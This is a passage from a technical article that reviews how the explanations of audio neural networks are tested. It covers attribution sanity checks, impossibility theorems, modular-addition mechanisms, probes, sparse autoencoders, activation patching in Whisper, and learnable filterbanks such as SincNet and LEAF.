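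Both teams also asked 15 people to listen. On five mixtures, L-MAC got an average rating of 64.0 out of 100, and Listen to Interpret got 50.8. A version of L-MAC with extra training to stay closer to the original sound got 66.7, but it did worse on a measure of faithfulness. On mixtures of two sounds, its selection raised the classifier's confidence in only 37.6% of recordings, against 60.6% for the original L-MAC.

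In the study by Parekh and colleagues, listeners saw the name of the predicted class and rated how well the explanation matched that class's sound in the recording, so a clean extract of a barking dog will get a high rating even if the network used only the start of each bark. Parekh and colleagues say that an understandable explanation need not be a faithful one. They chose only recordings in which the predicted sound was present and audible, so the ratings can't show whether listeners would notice a network that uses the wrong cue.

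### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test that replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the saliency map. If the map hardly changes, it depends mostly on the input and cannot explain what the network learned. On images, some gradient-based maps still looked like the output of an edge detector after randomization.

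Paissan and colleagues ran the test on their sound classifier. The Grad-CAM maps stayed practically unchanged, which counts heavily against them despite their respectable results in the table. The L-MAC maps soon stopped resembling the originals.

The test was easy for L-MAC to pass, however, because its decoder had learned from the trained classifier's activations, and random weights produce activations unlike those. Its masks would probably break down whether or not they had been faithful. So although failing the test can rule out a method, passing it doesn't show that the method is faithful.

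### Deleting parts of the signal

A more demanding test deletes the parts of the signal with the highest scores and measures how much the output suffers. Becker and colleagues did this with a network that recognises digits from the raw waveform with 92.5% accuracy. Setting 1% of the samples to zero at random reduced accuracy to 92%. Choosing the loudest samples reduced it to 85%, and choosing those with the highest LRP scores reduced it to 77%. The scores therefore contain information about the network, although choosing samples by loudness alone produced about half the drop in accuracy.

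The trouble is that deleting samples also adds something. In the 1,000 Hz cosine from the tone detector, the samples with the highest scores are the peaks and troughs, which make up every fourth sample. Setting them to zero leaves

½cos(πn/4) − ½cos(3πn/4)

The 1,000 Hz tone has lost half its amplitude, and a 3,000 Hz tone of the same strength has appeared. The simple detector does not respond to 3,000 Hz, but a deep network might, and its output would then change for a reason unrelated to the scores.

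Deleting whole frequencies avoids this artefact. When Vielhaben and colleagues did this on spoken digits, LRP was best at identifying the important frequencies, followed by integrated gradients, gradient times input and plain gradients. Recordings with missing frequencies are still unlike the training data, and the damage may differ between deleting samples and deleting frequencies, so Vielhaben and colleagues don't use deletion to decide which of the two is more informative. Comparing methods on the same kind of deletion is more reliable, but still imperfect, because the parts deleted depend on the method.

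To avoid the artefacts, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-scoring parts from all the recordings, training a new network on what is left, and comparing its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. Because the new network is trained on recordings with gaps, the gaps should no longer distort its output. L-MAC also passed this test.

But after retraining, the test concerns a different network. For the digit recogniser that identified zeros by their noise, a faithful map would mark the noise. Once the noise is deleted, a new network can learn the spoken word "zero" instead and still do well, so the correct explanation would fail the test. Retraining shows only whether the deleted parts carried information that the rest of the recording lacks, so it does not reveal what the original network used.

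### What the impossibility results rule out

The tests so far apply to particular methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on all methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients meets both conditions.

With one input the reason is easy to see. Let x be the loudness of a tone, and compare two networks:

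f(x) = x

g(x) = 2x − 4·max(0, x − 0.75)

If two models both output 0 for silence and 1 for a tone of amplitude x = 1, a complete attribution method with silence as its baseline gives the tone a score of 1 in both. When the tone becomes 10% louder, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.8, a difference that can't be predicted from the score.

The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. For any score an input might receive and any way the output might respond to small changes in that input, some model has both. An engineer who has only the scores can therefore do no better than guess what a small change would do. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough for the output to bend between the baseline and the input, as deep networks are. It shows that misleading cases exist, but not how often training produces them.

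An engineer can't use such scores alone to predict the output for a slightly different signal or to decide how to change the signal to get a different output, two abilities that make a designed filter transparent. A plain gradient does give the right direction for a tiny change, but it can miss parts of the signal that matter when a detector's output has levelled off.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring each input separately fails even for very simple functions whose inputs work together. For example, a detector might output 1 when two tones are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either tone lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. If each tone's score is the effect of removing it, the scores add up to 2, but the effect of removing both is only 1. *Sum-of-Parts* instead scores groups of inputs, so the two tones together get a score of 1. A person or another network still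 has to find the right groups.

### Using scores to choose experiments

Attribution is easier to justify as a source of hypotheses that an engineer then tests. Becker and colleagues trained a network to tell men's voices from women's using spectrograms, with about 96% accuracy. LRP put most of the relevance at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the pitch of the voice and its first harmonics. To test this, they stretched or squeezed the frequency axis until each voice roughly matched the range of the other sex. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network was now mostly giving the opposite answer, as the hypothesis predicted.

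The experiment does not separate the effect of pitch from that of the resonances of the mouth and throat, because stretching moves both. It is still much better evidence than the map. For the spoken digits, Becker and colleagues found different maps for different digits but had trouble connecting them to speech sounds, so they had no comparably clear hypothesis to test.

In *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025) applied four explanation methods to a network that distinguishes two regional song types of Bewick's wren, a small North American bird, with 94.8% accuracy. LIME, which switches patches of the spectrogram on and off at random and fits a simple model to the results, highlighted different patches each time they ran it, and sometimes empty ones. Grad-CAM often marked the reverberation after songs of one type. DeepLIFT,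 which compares activations with those for a reference image, marked only the song itself, and Faruqui and colleagues judged its maps the most interpretable for bird experts.

But Grad-CAM's map may be faithful even though it looks like a mistake. Reverberation depends on the surroundings as well as the song, so a network could use it to recognise where a recording came from. In that case the fault would be in the network. The map may also have extended past the end of the song merely because it is coarse. Removing the reverberation from the recordings and running the network again would be a more useful check than judging which map looks sensible.

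Radio engineers have the same problem, and their signals are even harder to interpret by eye. In their survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask that explanations refer to quantities such as channel state or modulation type instead of raw input values. They cite a study in which a network's time-frequency activation maps looked interpretable, but the network relied too much on cues related to signal power, and its performance dropped sharply under practical impairments.

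Even a faithful score doesn't explain what happens inside the network. Das and Hitzler (2026) point out in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* that most explanations of audio networks still show which part of a recording mattered, but not what the hidden units compute from it.

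## Testing what the internal components do

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal components that produce it, which can be single units, layers or larger modules. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, require the connection to be causal, so that changing the component changes the behaviour.

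Researchers have come closest to a full explanation with a small network that adds numbers. It does this using sines and cosines, so most of the mathematics is familiar from the two-tap average.

### A network that adds like a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network scores each possible answer from 0 to 112, and its answer is the one with the highest score. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right.

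A clock adds modulo 12 by turning its hand. The network does the same with several hands that move at different speeds. It represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the position of a hand that has turned through the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets the speed. The network then adds the angles for a and b with two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

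sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The score for a candidate answer c is roughly a sum over the frequencies in use:

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

If c is correct, every cosine is 1. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998, and a little noise could change the result. The network uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6, because no wrong answer brings all five cosines close to 1.

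Nanda and colleagues took a Fourier transform of the table that turns numbers into activations and found only six sizeable frequencies out of a possible 56. To test whether the network used these frequencies, they replaced parts of it with formulas. In 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation, and substituting the formulas for those units' activations raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly worsened the network's performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

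The researchers also used the account to track progress that the test score did not show. The network first memorised its training pairs and performed poorly on new pairs for thousands of passes through the data. By measuring the contribution of the five frequencies, they found that the adding mechanism formed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. They still could not predict when the test score would jump.

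### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In one of them they fixed the attention, which the original network had used to multiply. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, so their first layers looked alike. But the network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. The horizontal coordinate of the midpoint is

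½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

The same identity gives the gain of the two-tap average. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel, just as neighbouring samples of a 4,000 Hz tone do, so the algorithm can't get their sum from their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the "pizza", because the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of opposite slices, and they call the earlier one the "clock".

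The two algorithms predict different scores. With the pizza, the correct answer's score contains the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues restricted the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have been taken as reasonable evidence for the clock. The network got 32.8% of its answers right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, because the circles fail on different inputs.

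Neither study explained how the hidden ReLUs turn the incoming waves into the outgoing ones. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for pizza networks. A ReLU applied to a pure tone creates a harmonic at twice the frequency, which was a fault in Narwaria's ReLU network. Here the harmonic is useful, because the midpoint contains half the angle that the network needs. Each hidden unit rectifies the wave at its own phase φ, and its output weights have the phase 2φ. Over many units with evenly spread phases, the original tone and the other harmonics cancel, and the sum approximates an integral over one full cycle of φ:

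∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

With this formula, Yip and colleagues could put limits on the layer's error without running the network on every pair. Researchers still disagree about some details of even this small network. Zhong and colleagues found extra circles with doubled frequencies and thought they hardly affected the final answers, while Yip and colleagues argue that these circles make up for the blind spots.

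Researchers can also miss a mechanism by applying the wrong transform. Networks that multiply modulo a prime appeared to use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a Fourier transform suited to addition. Multiplying two powers of the same number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A transform that arranges the numbers by exponent shows only a few frequencies.

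Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual work and is specific to one small task. The analysis was also easier because mathematicians already know several ways to add. Nobody has a formula for turning sound into words, so studies of speech recognisers rely on more general tools.

### What a probe can decode

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while the network stays fixed. It computes Wh + b from the activations h and uses the result to predict a property of the input, such as the speaker's accent. If its predictions are accurate on new recordings, the activations contain information about that property.

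The network may still not use this information. Suppose a two-tap average has two hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = 0.5h₁

A probe can read the difference between the samples perfectly from h₂, but h₂ has no effect on the output.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) probed Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, in *Beyond Transcription*. In the version they used, a 32-layer encoder processes the sound and a 32-layer decoder writes the text. A probe on encoder layer 25 distinguished men's voices from women's with 94.6% accuracy. The researchers also studied Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a language model to the same encoder. When they asked it for the speaker's gender, it was right 87.8% of the time, so its activations contained more information about gender than its answers did. For accents, the paper's main text gives a best accuracy of 97.0% at layer 22, but its appendix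 gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25, so the true figure is unclear.

A probe on the decoder separated perfect transcripts from very bad ones with 93.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 88.1% on a second collection of recordings, and 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio on the first collection. A product could use such a probe to warn users about bad transcripts. Glazer and colleagues call the bad transcripts hallucinations, but they selected them by error rate alone, so ordinary mishearings count too. They also left out transcripts of middling quality, which are harder to classify.

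The claim that Whisper's encoder "understands semantics" is less convincing. Probes on its last layer distinguished categories of spoken words, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6%. But words in the same category can sound alike. Many country names end in "-ia", for instance, and countries were the easiest category to recognise. A fairer test would compare these results with probes for groups of words that share sounds but not meanings.

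### Splitting activations into features

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for properties they have no labels for, which probes cannot find. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer can represent more properties than it has units by giving each property its own pattern of activation across many units. Each unit then responds to several unrelated properties.

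Suppose a layer with two units represents laughter as (1, 0), whispering as (−0.5, 0.87) and sneezing as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three sounds. A sparse autoencoder could have three features, each of which multiplies the activations by one of these patterns, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. For laughter, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, so only the laughter feature is active. If someone laughs and whispers at once, the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the correct two are active, but at half strength. If all three sounds occur together, the activations cancel to zero. The method therefore works only if few properties are present at a time.

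In general, a sparse autoencoder takes the activations x, computes a longer list of features h, and uses the features to reconstruct the activations as x̂:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

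In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on all 12 encoder layers of a small Whisper model and of HuBERT, a network that learns from speech by predicting hidden stretches of it. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features. To enforce sparsity, they kept only the strongest features, about 50 at each moment, instead of using a penalty.

They then repeated the training with different random starting values to see whether the same features would appear. Two features counted as the same if they were active on largely the same audio. The paper's summary says that over 50% of features recur. For HuBERT, this is true only of the later layers:

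| HuBERT layer | Features that recur with other starting values | Features with a match in Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 50 (1%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 95 (2%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 65 (1%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 125 (2%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 180 (3%) |

Features from HuBERT and Whisper rarely match. Aparin and colleagues suspect this is because the two models were trained on different data and tasks. A list of features worked out for one network will therefore be of little use for another.

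Some features are easy to name, such as those for laughter or the beginning and end of speech. Other information is spread across many features. The researchers had to delete 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, to erase the spoken letter "A" almost entirely. The other vowels remained until the researchers had deleted more than 27%, so the features partly separate the vowels, but no single feature represents "A".

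### Changing the features

Whisper sometimes transcribes speech where there is only noise. Aparin and colleagues looked for the 100 features that best predicted these false detections, shifted each in the opposite direction by an amount α, and passed the reconstructed activations on to the rest of the network. They compared this with a baseline steering vector. The first three rows show the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper took for speech:

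| Test | No steering | Baseline vector | Features, α = 1 | Features, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN (non-speech) | 33% | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| FSD50K (non-speech) | 26% | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| WHAM (non-speech) | 51% | 32% | 14% | 3% |
| Word errors on clean speech | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

With α = 1, false detections fell by 70% on average. The researchers chose the features using FSD50K, so the similar drops on the other two collections are good evidence that the effect is general. With α = 3, Whisper almost stopped mistaking noise for speech, but it could no longer transcribe real speech. The baseline cut false detections by about 40% and added fewer word errors, so its smaller reduction may come partly from gentler steering. Word errors were measured on clean recordings, so the steered network might still miss quiet or noisy speech.

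In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) connected features to quantities engineers can measure. They trained sparse autoencoders on networks that compress sound, then trained probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the features. The probes predicted pitch with 75% to 87% accuracy across 66 classes, but timbre with only 17% to 46% accuracy across 20 classes. Adding a probe's weights to the features moved a recording towards a chosen pitch, such as C5, and left its other properties largely unchanged. This is similar to changing a parameter of a designed system, but Paek and colleagues demonstrate it with a few examples and do not measure how often it works.

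### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests a component without first splitting it into features. The researcher runs the network on one input and stores the activations, then runs it on a second input, replaces one component's activation with the stored one, and sees how the output changes.

In the two-tap average with hidden units h₁ and h₂, a probe could read information from either unit, but patching shows that only h₁ affects the output. For the input (1, 1), the hidden values are 2 and 0, and the output is 1. For (1, −1), they are 0 and 2, and the output is 0. Patching h₁ from the first run into the second changes the output from 0 to 1, while patching h₂ leaves it at 0.

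Cirillo and colleagues applied the method to a vision transformer that classifies spectrograms of the everyday sounds in ESC-50 with 88% accuracy. Each block of a transformer has an attention module, followed by a feed-forward module that processes each part of the input separately. Each module adds its result to a running total that goes on to the next block. The researchers stored the activations for a recording of a vacuum cleaner and patched them, one feed-forward module at a time, into the run for a recording of rain. Patching the first module raised the "vacuum cleaner" score from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner". Patching the second or third module alone also changed the answer. (The scores are the network's raw values, before it converts them to probabilities.)

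Replacing the activations of the first three modules changes the model's answer, so these modules carry enough information about the recording to alter the prediction. Cirillo and colleagues conclude that they are causally responsible for the "vacuum cleaner" prediction. That is true in this sense, but it doesn't show that the modules recognise vacuum cleaners. Replacing the whole spectrogram would also change the answer, even though a spectrogram doesn't recognise anything, and a module that only passed on a slightly processed copy of the sound could give the same result.

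The example also doesn't show which information matters, because the two recordings probably differ in loudness, background and microphone as well as in the source of the sound. It also uses only one pair of recordings. To find out what a module computes, an engineer could change only one property of a recording, such as a steady hum, and then patch between the original and edited versions. For the speech recogniser, "ship" and "chip" are convenient because inserting a short silence before the "sh" can make a listener hear "chip". If patching one module at that moment changes the recognised word, the module carries information about the silence. Showing how the module uses that information would still require a formula that can replace the module, as in the adding network.

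### Patching a speech recogniser

Glazer and colleagues used patching to study two kinds of error in Whisper. In the first, Whisper replaces an unlikely word with a similar-sounding likely one. To test this, they synthesised 700 sentences containing an unlikely word, such as "white lice" for "white rice", and Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 of them. The researchers then patched in activations from a recording of white noise, one component at a time. In 130 of those 153 cases, at least one patch in the encoder made Whisper write the spoken word. They conclude that the encoder, which many people assume processes only sound, is also biased towards plausible meanings.

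However, patches in the decoder restored the word in 126 cases, and patches in at least one of the two halves, encoder or decoder, restored it in 136. In at least 120 cases, a patch in either half was enough, so it is hard to tell where the error arises. With so many components to try, a patch may also change a close decision by chance. Applying the same patches to sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often they introduce errors.

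The second error is repetition. Whisper can write "hey" hundreds of times when a speaker says it ten times. The researchers patched activations from normal speech into the decoder for 102 recordings that tend to cause this error. The decoder reads the encoder's activations through cross-attention, and patching this module at layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases. Patching a single attention head in layer 18, a small part of that layer's attention module, stopped it in 78.1%. Patching the decoder's other modules had no measurable effect.

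This is better evidence of location than the "rice" experiment, because most components failed the same test. An engineer could try to repair the fault by altering that one head. Glazer and colleagues suggest this need not harm normal transcription, but they give no error rate for ordinary speech.

### From components to circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. A program can find one automatically by starting at the output and working backwards, removing one connection at a time. It compares the network's output probabilities before and after each removal. If the probabilities differ by less than a threshold τ, the program leaves the connection out. Otherwise, it puts the connection back. The connections that remain form the circuit.

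This requires at least one run of the network for every connection. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the gradient of the output measure M by the change in the activation:

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_new − h_old)

Two runs and one gradient calculation give estimates for all components at once. But like plain gradients, these estimates can be zero for a component that matters.

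Cirillo and colleagues illustrate the faster method with a six-layer network that removes noise from small images. They estimate the effect of setting each layer's activations to zero and call the three highest-scoring layers the circuit responsible for the image. If the six layers form a simple chain, all six are necessary, because zeroing any of them would cut the output off from the input. The scores describe how sensitive the output is to small changes in each layer, so calling the top three a circuit overstates what the scores show.

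### Objections, replies and controls

Critics doubt that the features of a sparse autoencoder always describe what a network has learned. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoder features from language models with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Even a random network preserves some of the structure in its inputs. An untrained speech network would respond differently to laughter and to silence, so a "laughter" feature on its own is weak evidence of learning. Randomising the weights is therefore a useful control, as it was for attribution maps.

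It is also hard to check whether the features are the right ones, because nobody knows the true features of a large network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which they know the units. Each layer has 8,192 hidden units, and only eight can be active at a time. They trained a sparse autoencoder with the same number of features and the same limit on how many are active. They compared the direction that each unit adds to the layer's output with the closest feature. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.465. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, scored 0.709. This suggests that features match the network's real units better when the method has to imitate a computation as well as reconstruct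 its result.

Linear probes are a simpler alternative to sparse autoencoders. According to Aparin and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features had no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks. A probe is therefore the natural first choice for an engineer who has labelled examples and wants to detect a known property. But sparse autoencoders can find properties nobody has labelled. In Aparin's study, automatic captions for the features included "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing", which were missing from the datasets' labels. An engineer looking for an unexpected cue, such as a source tag or a stretch of silence, may find this more useful than higher accuracy on a known property.

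Circuits have a similar problem, because several can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a detector outputs min(1, a + b), and both a and b are 1. If a program removes a first, the output doesn't change, but the program must then keep b. If it starts with b, it keeps a. Both results are valid circuits, but neither shows that the detector has a backup. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that even very small networks can contain many circuits that reproduce their behaviour. Cirillo and colleagues add that a circuit can change with the input data, and that a small change in the threshold can produce a different one.

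The rival explanations may agree at a higher level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that different networks trained on modular addition share a single abstract algorithm. That description may be enough for a mathematician, but an engineer who wants to know which inputs will cause errors still has to distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm, because only the pizza algorithm is prone to errors on opposite numbers.

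Researchers can detect backups more easily if they test a circuit in two ways. Korznikov and colleagues first switch off everything outside the circuit, then switch off only the circuit, and each time compare the probability of the predicted word with its original value. In one example, their model continued a story about a hungry boy who "went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 units kept 95% of the original probability of "eat". With the circuit switched off, the model still kept 20%, so other units can partly do the same job.

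Other controls address the weaknesses of particular studies. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers also train probes on random labels, to see how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers who use steering or patching should report any damage to the model's performance on ordinary inputs, as Aparin and colleagues did, and repeat the experiment with many pairs of recordings and in both directions. Those who identify circuits should report results for several thresholds and datasets. The most demanding control, suggested by the work on adding networks, is to write down a rival to the proposed algorithm and find an input on which the two would behave differently.

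## Building in parts with physical meaning

Testing a finished network's components is slow because nobody knows beforehand what any of them does. Narwaria recommends deciding some of this before training. In his two-step procedure, an engineer develops a base model that relies on prior knowledge of the problem, then refines it with data from the application. For example, if training could adjust only the two weights of a two-tap filter, the result would have a frequency response whatever the data contained.

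Narwaria expects such systems to be more accurate as well as more transparent, although his lecture note doesn't test this. Engineers were building similar networks before he wrote it, with mixed results.

### Filters with two cutoffs

Some speech networks take the raw waveform as input, and their first layer is a bank of linear filters. Usually, training chooses every tap of every filter. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, let it choose only two numbers per filter, a lower cutoff f₁ and an upper cutoff f₂. The taps then follow from a formula:

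g[n] = 2f₂ · sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ · sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

The cutoffs are fractions of the sampling rate. Each term is a low-pass filter, so their difference is a band-pass filter, which keeps the frequencies between f₁ and f₂. A perfect band-pass filter would need infinitely many taps, so SincNet cuts the filter off at a fixed length and tapers the ends.

A layer of 80 free filters with 100 taps each has 8,000 weights to learn, while the SincNet version has 160. Doubling the filter length raises the free layer's count to 16,000 but leaves SincNet's at 160.

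An engineer can read each passband in hertz and move it. To reproduce Narwaria's redesign, which lowered a cutoff from 2,000 to 1,250 Hz, the engineer would change f₂ from 0.25 to about 0.156 at 8,000 samples a second. But the later layers would have been trained on the old filter's output, so accuracy might drop until someone retrained them.

Those later layers are still opaque. Ravanelli and Bengio's network has three layers of 2,048 units near its output, with 8.4 million weights in the connections between them. The cutoffs are also less exact than they look. At 16,000 samples a second, a tapered filter with 251 taps needs roughly 200 Hz to go from passing frequencies to blocking them, so a filter with cutoffs 30 Hz apart would still let through a band over 100 Hz wide.

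Ravanelli and Bengio compared SincNet with a network that had the same architecture but free filters. On TIMIT, a collection with 462 speakers, SincNet misidentified the speaker in 0.85% of sentences and the free network in 1.65%, or about 12 errors compared with 23. On the larger Librispeech, the rates were 0.96% and 1.00%. So the constraint on SincNet's filters did not reduce accuracy, and it helped more on the smaller dataset.

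They also added up the responses of all the learned filters and found that the resulting curve had three peaks, one at the pitch of human voices and two where many vowels have their first and second resonances. They conclude that the filterbank had adapted to recognising speakers. But the filters started at cutoffs spaced on the mel scale, an approximation to human pitch perception that puts more filters at low frequencies. Ravanelli and Bengio compare the learned curve with the free filters' curve, not with the starting curve, so part of the pattern may have been there before training.

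Other papers interpret learned cutoffs in the same way. *SincQDR-VAD* (2025), which detects speech in noise (voice activity detection, or VAD), describes its filters as having "a frequency distribution optimized for VAD tasks". *SincDPNet* (2026), which recognises bathroom activities from sound with only a few thousand parameters, examines its learned passbands in hertz.

A label in hertz can also be wrong. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an in-house network for brain recordings divided its filter frequencies by the sampling rate twice. At 200 samples a second, for example, a filter labelled 10 Hz would pass 0.05 Hz. An engineer can find this fault by feeding in a 10 Hz tone, which is much easier than testing a free filter with no label.

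### Learning the whole front end

Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, made more of the early processing learnable while keeping each part recognisable. LEAF starts with 40 Gabor filters, each a sinusoid inside a bell-shaped window, and training chooses their centre frequencies and bandwidths. The program then computes the energy in each band, smooths it with a learned low-pass filter and evens out the loudness:

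output = (E/(ε + M)^α + δ)^r − δ^r

M(t) = (1 − s) · M(t−1) + s · E(t)

E is the band's energy, M is its running average, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets α, δ, r and s for each band. With α near 1, the division largely removes a steady background level. With s at its starting value of 0.04, the average reaches back about 25 measurements, or a quarter of a second. An engineer can therefore tell from s how quickly each band adjusts to a new noise level.

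On eight tasks, from birdsong to language identification, LEAF averaged 76.9% accuracy. A fixed mel spectrogram averaged 73.9%, and unconstrained filters initialized as a mel filterbank averaged 72.9%. SincNet averaged 73.1% but was about ten points better than LEAF at identifying speakers. The unconstrained filters became spiky and scattered across the spectrum, so constraining the filters improved both accuracy and readability here.

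Most of LEAF's lead over the mel spectrogram came from its learned loudness control. When Zeghidour and colleagues added this control to the fixed mel filters, the average rose to 76.4%, while LEAF's filters with ordinary logarithmic compression reached 74.6%.

Even the overall lead may depend on how the models are trained. In *EfficientLEAF*, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) trained models with a fixed mel filterbank, LEAF and a faster version of LEAF on six tasks, lowering the learning rate during training. No front end was consistently better. LEAF scored well above the mel filterbank on language identification (91.5% against 85.6%) and well below it on emotion recognition (50.2% against 58.8%).

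### Filters that stay near their starting values

Zeghidour and colleagues noticed that LEAF's learned filters did not deviate much from the mel scale, and took this as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tested this explanation by starting the same kind of filterbank in four different ways. Two starts, mel and Bark, imitate human hearing. A third spaced the filters evenly, and the fourth placed them at random. The researchers then measured how far each filter moved, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap with the original):

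| Starting filters | Speech detection: movement | F1, filters fixed | F1, filters learned | Bird species: movement | Accuracy, filters fixed | Accuracy, filters learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.07 | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1% | 71.5% |

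If training found the best filters for a task, the four sets of starting filters should end up similar, with similar scores. In speech detection, they mostly stayed close to where they started. The random filters could have scored much better by moving towards any of the other sets, but their score hardly changed. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the training method is at fault because it gets stuck near its starting point.

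The bird results are less discouraging. The random filters moved towards even spacing, and their accuracy rose by more than three points. The measure of movement also needs careful interpretation, because low-frequency mel filters are so narrow that a small shift in hertz counts as a large distance.

Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, found that the filters did not move appreciably on three speech tasks, although the loudness step changed. They suggest that the initial filters may be optimal. This is hard to reconcile with Anderson's results, since four different filterbanks cannot all be optimal. The exact filters may instead matter little because later layers compensate for them. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022), random initial filters worked nearly as well as mel-scale ones on a large collection of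 everyday sounds. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner got the filters to move by raising the filters' learning rate, but classification got worse.

A learned cutoff reliably shows what the filter does but is only weak evidence of what the task needs. Before treating a learned filterbank as a finding about the task, an engineer should plot it against its starting values and retrain it from different ones. It also helps to freeze the filters at their starting values and see whether accuracy drops. In Anderson's study, an ordinary mel spectrogram detected speech better than all four learned filterbanks by one measure, the AUC (0.881 against at most 0.858).

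Knowing which part learns is still useful because it can show where to repair a model, which is rarely as obvious in an opaque network. Meng and colleagues took an emotion recogniser trained on clean speech and retrained only its loudness step, which has four numbers per band, on a small set of noisy recordings. This recovered some of the accuracy lost to noise.

Another response is to let the filters change while the network runs. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to reset each filter's bandwidth every 11 milliseconds. The design beat LEAF on all eight datasets. In speaker identification, the relative gain in accuracy was 34% with one classifier but less than 6% with another. An engineer can plot the bandwidths and see that the filters generally widen when the sound gets louder. But the front end no longer has a single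 frequency response, and the network that sets the bandwidths has no physical parameters.

### Scattering transforms

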